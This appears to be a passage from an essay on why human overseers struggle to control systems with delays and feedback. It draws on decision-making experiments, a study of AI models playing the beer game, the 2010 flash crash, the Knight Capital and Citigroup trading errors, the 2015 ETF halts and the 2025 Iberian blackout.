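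Berndt Brehmer studied these delays with a simulated forest fire. The participant acts as a fire chief, watching a map of 324 squares and sending out up to eight fire-fighting units. The fire spreads while the units travel, so the chief must plan for its size when they arrive. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder summarise earlier results showing that people learned to cope with travel time by responding quickly and with many units, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. They suggest this is because people can watch units move across the map but have to infer that a report is out of date.

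The ten students in Brehmer and Nählinder's first experiment responded successfully but crudely, sending an average of 3.2 units to fires that needed one and 4.2 to fires that needed four. They also used the time before a fire broke out to spread their units around the forest. When the researchers prevented this in a second experiment with 40 students, performance fell, and the students no longer distinguished between fires that needed few units and fires that needed many.

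Sending too many units works if the spare ones are not needed elsewhere. The same strategy causes problems in the beer game, because every surplus order eventually arrives. An overseer who learns to respond quickly and forcefully in one system may therefore make things worse in another. Halting everything at the first doubtful reading can be a good or bad habit, depending on what the halt causes.

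### Towns, famines and a department store

In one of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's simulations, 12 participants managed Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Most improved farming and medical care, and the results looked good for years. But the population grew faster than the food supply, and famine followed. A reviewer assessing any one of the farming or medical measures on its own would probably have approved it.

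In another of Dörner's simulations, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. The more successful mayors asked why things happened and tested their assumptions, while the less successful ones tended to treat their first explanation as true. Dörner and Güss later used simulations of a chocolate company, a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel and wildfires to classify errors. These simulations resemble real administration more closely than the beer game does, but they contain so many variables that it's hard to say which one caused a participant to fail.

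In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute, and asked when the most people were inside. Nearly everyone could read off when the most people entered, but fewer than half could tell when the store was fullest. Many chose the moment when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, but the store keeps filling after that for as long as more people enter than leave.

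This task had no delay, feedback or time pressure. Someone watching a review queue could make the same mistake and relax when arrivals start to fall, even though the backlog is still growing. The graph contains everything they need to avoid the mistake, so more data might not help.

### Practice, displays and decision aids

Practice helped in some of these experiments. Diehl's students improved over their 13 trials. In the first fire-fighting experiment, performance improved after the first seven fires, with no measurable improvement after that. Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 practice fires and showed them the right answer after every mistake, but the students did not measurably improve. They tended to send extra units to be safe instead of learning how many each fire needed.

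People learn less from experience when results arrive late. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports two experiments with a simulated service firm, in which delays could lead people to settle on a poor strategy. In the beer game, blaming the customers can also keep players from learning, because it gives them no reason to change their own orders.

Better information also helps only in part. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how customer demand would vary, but orders still varied more the closer players were to the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Letting players see one another's stock reduced this effect but did not eliminate it, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

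Changing the display may not be enough to help people control systems with delays and feedback. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting results and found that, with both, participants recognised the complexity but couldn't cope with it effectively. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a 1999 review, describes the evidence on interfaces and decision aids as disputed.

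A more promising aid would calculate the total that people neglect. In the power-line example, the screen could show the 100 units committed instead of the 60 units flowing. The reviewer would then only have to make an easy comparison, but this works only if the designer knew which quantity to add up.

### Would experts do better?

These results may not apply to experienced operators, because most of the participants were students playing an unfamiliar game. Sterman's sample did include executives, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier papers that found similar results for students and managers. But a manager who plays the beer game for an afternoon is still a novice at it. A controller with ten years at one chemical plant has seen how that plant responds, even when the effects take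 hours to appear, as they do in some industrial processes (Brehmer, 1989, *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*).

Brehmer and Elg accept that people manage many dynamic systems outside the laboratory, and suggest that they do it by simplifying the task. Many American cities place fire stations so that a crew can reach any house within a set number of minutes, which spares the fire chief some of the prediction that the students found so hard. Fire chiefs told Brehmer that most fires are alike and need hardly any thought. Some estimated that about 5% are very difficult. Such expertise is real, but it helps less in unusual cases, which are the ones an automated system is most likely to refer to a person.

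Companies keep records, and Sterman doesn't believe that real managers forget what they have ordered. He suspects the problem is that firms don't know what other firms have ordered. If ten developers see a shortage of offices and each starts a tower, none may know about the other nine until the towers open half empty. Reviewers could fail in the same way. Five people who approve connections to the same power line could each keep an accurate count of their own approvals and still overload the line together.

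The people in these experiments controlled the system themselves, whereas a human in the loop usually approves or rejects what software proposes. Reviewing might be easier, because the software could already have counted what is on order, or harder, because the reviewer sees the system only through the software's proposals. A researcher could test this by having software propose orders in the beer game, planting some that ignore beer already on order, and counting how many of those the players reject.

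### AI models in the same game

If people are bad at such tasks, an organisation could leave control to software. Long and colleagues replaced all four players in the beer game with AI models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models ran up about twice the students' costs. Newer models did better, even without special help. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model.

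The averages hide a lot of variation. Each model played 30 games with identical customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of worst game | Saving from a spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 3% |

The reported savings imply that student teams' costs averaged roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so the worst games with GPT-5 mini and Llama cost more than a typical student game. With Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed between games, but the differences grew towards the factory and as the weeks passed.

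Long and colleagues tried to steady Qwen's orders by asking it each question 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but this didn't help. They attribute the instability to systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on order, which recur when the question is repeated. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) also notes that AI models, like human players, fail to count everything on order. An organisation that uses one AI model to check another should therefore find out whether they make the same mistakes.

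A fixed spending cap, which stops an agent from placing huge orders, worked without improving the model's understanding. Training the models on the costs of the whole supply chain worked better still, but a company needs reliable data on those costs. None of the three models is nearly as good as the best now available, so their costs are a poor guide to what AI can do. The experiment does show that an automated controller can beat people on average and still make the mistake typical of people.

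### Ashby's law

Some theorists argue that the difficulty lies deeper than people's habits. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, where any single response leaves different disturbances with different results,

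number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

If 12 kinds of fault can occur and a reviewer can only approve or reject, the system can still end up in at least six states. The reviewer would need 12 responses to keep it in one state.

The law is mathematical, so it applies only where its assumption holds. That assumption often fails because one response can deal with many disturbances. Switching off a bench saw makes it safe whether the blade is loose, the guard is missing or the wood has jammed. A reviewer who can only say no may therefore be enough where stopping is safe. The law is a bigger problem for a Patriot crew or a person assisting driverless cars, because stopping can also do harm and different situations call for different actions.

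Having enough possible responses doesn't guarantee control. Players in the beer game could order any number of cases, but they struggled to know how many to order. A reviewer given more options could have the same difficulty.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the staff. In these systems, failures affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, which Perrow called complex interactions. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to stop and recover.

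Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Like players in the beer game, the operators acted on the readings in front of them, but their readings were also misleading.

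When a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling, the people in charge face conflicting demands. They need the freedom to investigate the interactions on the spot, but the tight coupling requires an immediate, rehearsed response. The Patriot crew had to do both within a minute. Perrow thought that no organisation could do this reliably, and that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

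Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem both complex and tightly coupled but have had few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. Perrow could reply that these systems still have some accidents. His theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, and because he rated each industry's complexity and coupling by judgement instead of measuring them.

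The experiments suggest that people can lose control of a system even without Perrow's conditions. People do so in the beer game, although it has four players, a few simple rules and a week between decisions, and nothing in it breaks. Coupling can also change during an incident. Driverless cars on open streets can stop independently, but once they queue, each depends on the car in front.

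## Automated trading losses in 2010, 2012 and 2022

Trading software can send thousands of orders a second, whereas players in the beer game had a week between decisions. Each order can also move the prices that other programs respond to. Automated trading went badly wrong in 2010, 2012 and 2022, in episodes that lasted between 13 and 45 minutes. Regulators later published detailed accounts of what people and automatic limits did during these episodes.

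### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On an already volatile afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

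The table is based on a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. Fast traders and other buyers absorb the first sales. |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and prices fall rapidly. Some traders buy futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
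| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange pauses trading in E-minis. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady, then start to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are almost back to where they were before the fall. |

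Sellers tie their sales to volume because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very quickly and avoids holding large positions, often do this. If they buy from the selling program and resell to one another, volume rises and the program sells faster in response.

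A simple model gives an idea of how strong this feedback could be. Suppose X contracts a minute change hands for other reasons, the program sells S, and each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. The program's target for the next minute is then

0.09 × (X + mS).

If X is 10,000 and each contract changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. They settle at about 1,640 if each contract changes hands five times, and eventually reach 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

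The real value of m is uncertain, but fast traders clearly passed contracts on. If the program met its 9% target, about 390,000 contracts changed hands between 2:32 and 2:45. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts.

They also found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Someone reviewing one of these traders' programs that afternoon might therefore have seen nothing unusual.

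Researchers still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the 2010 crash. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders designed to execute immediately, while other researchers found that about half of its orders were. Another group found that trading was already abnormal hours before the crash. The regulators' account drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' work, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

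### Why five seconds helped

The pause came from a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard against cascades of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange paused E-mini trading if a cascade would move the price more than six index points, or about half a percent.

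During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. This gave buyers a chance to return before the next sale.

Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. Regulators released their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). But the five-second pause worked even though nobody yet understood the crash. Futures might have recovered anyway, but so few buy orders were left that the timing is good evidence that the pause helped.

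During the recovery, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders at first stayed much lower than before, according to FIA, a futures industry body. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

The pause also covered only futures, and halting one market may not stop prices falling in a linked one. Some shares and funds kept falling after futures began to recover, partly because there were few buyers for small investors' stop-loss orders.

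### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had updated the software that sends its orders to exchanges in time for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

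Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked. The 2012 update reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Reusing the switch would have been harmless if Knight had replaced the old code on all eight of its servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

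Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". There was time to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders. It could not register that it had filled them, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

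Senior staff were on the loop and saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account also collected trades from other sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left the old function active there too, so more customer orders set off the same fault. Staff could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the software, without first diagnosing the fault, but Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to do that.

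An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If they grew steadily, an automatic stop would have halted trading after about one second, and at the same rate of loss Knight would have lost around $140,000.

Human review could also have worked if it had happened earlier. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. Knight installed the update over several days, so a reviewer would have had plenty of time for this simple check.

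### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

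A missing price feed then hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that should have shown the order's total value. With no price available, the software multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader saw the expected digits and continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises the safety of British banks, says that 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits, which a trader can't override, and the rest concerned soft limits, which a trader can override. The warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it stated only that the total could not be found.

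The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final box correctly showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
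| Automatic controls suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading program was spreading its sales over the day, which limited the damage, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

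The hard limits applied only to individual orders, at $2 billion or 200 million shares each. A hard limit on total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

Another control suspended sales of a share if its price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

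Two teams should have noticed the mistake. One was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. Staff there were phoning colleagues and searching the news to find out why the market was falling, and they didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had discovered the mistake from a risk screen that showed the wrong total.

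### Why more alerts would not have been enough

Before the market opened, Knight's staff had time to act, but nothing alerted them because nobody had the job of reading the emails. A single alert that someone had to answer might have prevented the loss. Once the market opened, staff knew that something was wrong but could not find the cause in time. By then they needed an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, and more warnings would have added little.

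Another warning would probably not have helped at Citigroup, where the order had already triggered 711. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes, longer than the order was trading. After an incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that such pop-ups appeared frequently, according to the PRA. Citigroup's internal auditors had found that year that managers didn't monitor whether overrides were appropriate. Traders had probably come to click through the warnings routinely, as users do with coding agents' prompts.

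Cutting the number of alerts can also go wrong, as the filter at Citigroup did. Ranking alerts by the size of the problem is safer. In May 2018, another Citigroup monitoring tool listed alerts without ranking them by value, and staff worked through them in sequence. They noticed one too late, so the bank bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million.

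### Limits that people set in advance

The main remedies leave people in charge but have them decide before trading starts. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that fall outside set ranges of price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

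The rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule. The annual certificate had not helped. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and the chief executive then signed the certificate without noticing the mistake. Moving a decision to a quieter time makes careful review possible, but people can still approve it without checking.

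Someone also has to choose the limits. Eleven days after its mistaken order, Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion hard limit on baskets. That limit would stop a $58 million order entered with two extra zeros ($5.8 billion) but not one entered with a single extra zero ($580 million). Citigroup also cut the limit on a single share from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%.

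Tighter limits catch smaller mistakes but also block more legitimate trades, and blocking a trade is not always safe. The Citigroup trader was selling to offset a risk the bank had taken on for a client. If a limit had wrongly blocked the intended $58 million sale, the bank would have carried that risk until someone cleared the order.

Exchanges can also limit price movements. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced price bands, which pause trading in a single share or fund if its price moves too far from its recent average. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains the rules in force that day. For most large companies, the band was 5% either side of the average price over roughly the last five minutes. If that average was $100 and the lowest offer to sell stayed at $95 for more than 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five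 minutes.

A market-wide circuit breaker also stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. This threshold is too high to replace a firm's own limits. A similar rule in Europe would not have stopped trading during the 4% fall that accompanied Citigroup's order.

### When the halts did harm

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening after declines around the world. The SEC counted 1,278 automatic trading halts, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of investments and whose shares trade on an exchange.

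An ETF normally trades close to the value of the assets it holds. If a fund holds $100 of shares but trades at $80, a trader can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference, which pushes the two prices together. The trader can't buy the fund while its trading is halted. If the shares it holds are not trading, the trader can't sell them and may not know what they are worth.

Both problems occurred that morning. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Other exchanges were already trading these shares, but the missing opening prices made funds harder to value. The SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* that some exchange-traded products seemed to have traded far below the value of their holdings.

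The halts also slowed the recovery. *ETFs* (2016), by WisdomTree, which sells ETFs, notes that both rising and falling prices triggered halts. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many ETFs, limited how far a fund's price could rebound after a halt. SEC staff found that this limit may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

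Suppose a fund falls from $100 to $70 and each reopening can raise its price by at most 10%. It needs four reopenings to get back to $100 (at $77, $85, $93 and $100), which takes 20 minutes with a five-minute halt before each. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so even one halt could last as long as the market's rebound.

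Price bands treat each fund separately, but a market-wide fall affects many funds at once. Gerig and Murphy found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused that day. Those whose prices moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those whose prices moved least closely. Each halt might have been reasonable by itself, but together the halts interfered with the trades that keep funds' prices accurate.

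It is hard to say how much of the disruption the halts caused. Gerig and Murphy link the halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of waiting orders, which would have upset prices anyway. Delayed openings can't fully explain the disruption, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Without halts, some funds might have fallen further, as many did in 2010.

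The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because its input was out of date. The official S&P 500 used Friday's closing prices for companies that the New York exchange had not yet opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The main fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings were down 8% at live prices. With current prices, the index would probably have fallen past the 7% threshold, which would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since prices recovered within minutes.

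Circuit breakers may also encourage the selling they are meant to stop, if traders hurry to sell before a halt. In January 2016, China suspended a new market-wide breaker within a week, after it closed the stock market early on two of its first four days. Its thresholds were 5% for a pause and 7% for closing, so a further two-point fall after the pause was enough to end trading for the day.

American exchanges kept their trading halts but changed the rules for them. NYSE Arca proposed wider limits on reopening prices, and NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed extending halts until buy and sell orders were better balanced. The SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the SEC made it permanent in 2022.

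## The Iberian power blackout of April 2025

Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage around them gets too high, a safeguard for their equipment that resembles a trading halt. On 28 April 2025, each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and the resulting chain blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

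The blackout involved people supervising an automated grid, not AI. The operators were alert and had dealt with two other problems in the half hour before the collapse.

### What keeps voltage within bounds

Spain's main power lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Low voltage makes it harder for the grid to deliver power, and high voltage can damage equipment. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises voltage, and a shortage lowers it. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and heavily loaded ones consume it, so voltage tends to rise when demand is low.

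Thermal power plants, such as nuclear, gas and coal plants, have to absorb more reactive power as voltage rises. Shunt reactors, large coils connected to the grid, absorb it whenever they are switched on. Under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At the limit of those rules, a plant absorbed about 20 units of reactive power for every 100 units of electricity it produced. If it halved its output, it also halved its absorption, even if voltage was already too high.

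### Two oscillations and their side effects

The table combines a June 2025 Spanish government report with ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the European association of grid operators, and Power Magazine's account of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 p.m. | A first oscillation starts and lasts almost five minutes. |
| 12:04–12:05 | Operators switch off four shunt reactors because voltage is dipping. |
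| 12:07–12:08 | They connect five more power lines and cut exports to France. |
| 12:17–12:24 | They switch off four more reactors. |
| 12:19 | A second oscillation starts and lasts just over three minutes. |
| 12:20–12:25 | Operators cut exports to France again and connect two more lines. |
| 12:26–12:28 | With voltage now climbing, they switch on five reactors. |
| 12:32:00 | After a brief fall, voltage starts to rise steadily. |
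| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces producing another 928 MW disconnect. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:30 | Mainland Spain has no power. |

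In an oscillation, voltage and power flows swing rhythmically. The swings in these two cases repeated about every 1.6 seconds and every five seconds. If nothing damps the swings, they can grow until the grid breaks apart. During the first oscillation, voltage at Almaraz, a substation in western Spain, swung by as much as 31 kV.

Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's main grid, followed a procedure they had agreed with their French counterparts. They connected more lines to tie the parts of the grid more firmly together, and cut exports to reduce the strain on the link with France. Both oscillations died away.

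The same measures tended to raise voltage. Operators had kept the extra lines switched off because demand was low and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage. Cutting exports reduced the flow from solar plants in the south towards France, so the lines carried less and produced more reactive power. Plants that lowered their output to match the lower exports also absorbed less reactive power.

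The shunt reactors posed a similar problem. Voltage at Almaraz briefly fell below 375 kV during each oscillation, so operators had good reason to switch reactors off. They switched off eight, and by 12:32 they had switched only three of those back on, along with two others. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at that point.

A person checking each of these actions against the procedures would probably have approved it. By 12:30 the oscillations had stopped, and voltage was between 410 and 420 kV and falling.

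### How a safeguard spread the failure

At 12:32 the trend reversed. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW within a minute, and many small installations also reduced output or disconnected, some for unknown reasons. Red Eléctrica attributes part of the reduction to a cut in exports to Portugal, which operators had agreed on at 12:20 to damp the oscillations. At the Olmedilla substation, voltage rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds.

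When the plants near Granada disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power. The lines that had carried their electricity also became more lightly loaded and produced more reactive power. Voltage at the substation jumped from 418 to 424 kV.

The effect of a jump like this depends on how close other plants are to disconnecting. Suppose each group of plants that disconnects raises voltage everywhere by 6 kV, and three other groups will disconnect at 430, 435 and 440 kV. If voltage starts at 415 kV, losing one group takes it to 421 kV, and no other group disconnects. If it starts at 426 kV, the same loss takes it to 432 kV, which disconnects the 430 kV group. Voltage then rises to 438 and 444 kV, and the other two groups disconnect. The grid loses four groups instead of one because voltage was 11 kV higher at the start.

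Spain's rules left little room for such a jump in voltage. They allowed the main grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the cascade was the first of its kind in continental Europe's grid.

The emergency defences mainly addressed a different kind of failure. Losing power plants usually leaves a grid short of electricity, which lowers its frequency, the number of times the current alternates each second. Automatic equipment then cuts off some customers to restore the balance. It did so as designed on 28 April, but cutting off customers also reduced the load on the lines, and the government's committee thinks this probably pushed voltage even higher. After the last stage of cuts, voltages more than 20% above normal were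 still disconnecting plants.

### From minutes to seconds

Operators had 29 minutes between the start of the first oscillation and the final rise in voltage. After the Granada plants disconnected, operators had 19 seconds before the next large loss, and another followed about one second later. Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the Granada loss.

The government's chronology shows how long the available responses took.

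| Response | Who or what carried it out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start another thermal plant | Operators and plant staff | 90 minutes |
| Cut exports | Operators in two countries | 1 to 10 minutes from the call to the scheduled start |
| Switch on shunt reactors | Operators | 4 to 6 minutes after the second oscillation ended |
| Absorb more reactive power at a running thermal plant | The plant's controls | Continuous, but often too weak |
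| Disconnect a plant from high voltage | Automatic protection | Immediate, or a second or two |

gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, gives another measure of the speed. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. Under Europe's system for classifying grid incidents, high voltage has to last more than 30 seconds to count as a violation, so the grid collapsed before Spain had officially had one.

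### Whether faster operators could have stopped it

Even with nothing else to do, control-room operators need time to notice a change, decide what it means and choose which equipment to switch. The operators had no backlog of decisions and were not approving anything by reflex, so neither problem explains the failure. Extra staff could have switched several reactors at once, but they would have needed about as long to recognise the problem.

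Earlier in that half hour, operators had switched on five reactors in about two minutes. At that pace, an operator who started at 12:32:00 might have switched on two more before the Granada plants disconnected. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but it's unclear whether two more reactors would have been enough.

Operators also could not easily have known at 12:32:00 that anything was wrong. Voltage was within its limits, and at 12:33:00 it was still below 435 kV on the main grid, according to Red Eléctrica. An alarm set at the legal limit would have sounded too late to help. An alarm for any rise of 5 kV within 20 seconds would have sounded at Olmedilla about 40 seconds before the Granada loss. But voltage had been swinging all morning, so an alarm that sensitive might already have gone off many times, and operators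 might have learned to ignore it.

Operators had a better opportunity between 12:28 and 12:32, when they had time to switch on more reactors. They had reason not to, because voltage was already falling and had dipped too low twice in the previous half hour. A reactor is either on or off, so switching on too many could have made a third dip worse.

Other changes on the day would probably not have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations suggest that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with more inertia, the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. Operators had also fixed the flow on a direct-current link to France to help damp the oscillations, so the link kept exporting about 1,000 MW during the collapse. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* estimates that with the link in its usual mode,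 more than 12,000 MW of generation would still have disconnected within five seconds. That estimate comes from the company's own simulation, but the government's committee also doubted that the usual mode would have prevented the collapse.

People did much better at tasks that allowed more time. They damped both oscillations, and after the collapse they rebuilt the grid in separate sections and then joined them. They were meeting about half of Spain's demand by 10:30 p.m. and almost all of it by 7 a.m. In some places the remote controls failed, and crews had to drive to substations to restore power by hand.

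### What people had decided beforehand

Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal plants to control voltage on 28 April. One in the southwest broke down at 7:47 p.m. the day before, and Red Eléctrica arranged cover only until 9 a.m. Including plants running for other reasons, 11 thermal plants were connected at 12:30, the fewest on any day that year.

Red Eléctrica told the committee that its forecasts had shown adequate voltage and enough plants to control it. The committee found nine other days since the end of March when a similar set of plants in the area had run without apparent trouble. The decision therefore wasn't obviously reckless, but it left less protection against an unusual day. At 12:26 operators called on another plant in the south, which could start in 90 minutes only because it was still warm from running until 9 a.m. If Red Eléctrica had kept that plant running, it could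 have helped control voltage all morning.

There had also been a warning on 22 April, when a surge in voltage disconnected large industrial users and some of the substations that connect power plants to the grid. The government asked Red Eléctrica for an explanation, which arrived shortly before 11 a.m. on 28 April, about an hour and a half before the blackout. It listed several causes, including that few conventional plants were running and that wind and solar plants did not help to hold voltage steady.

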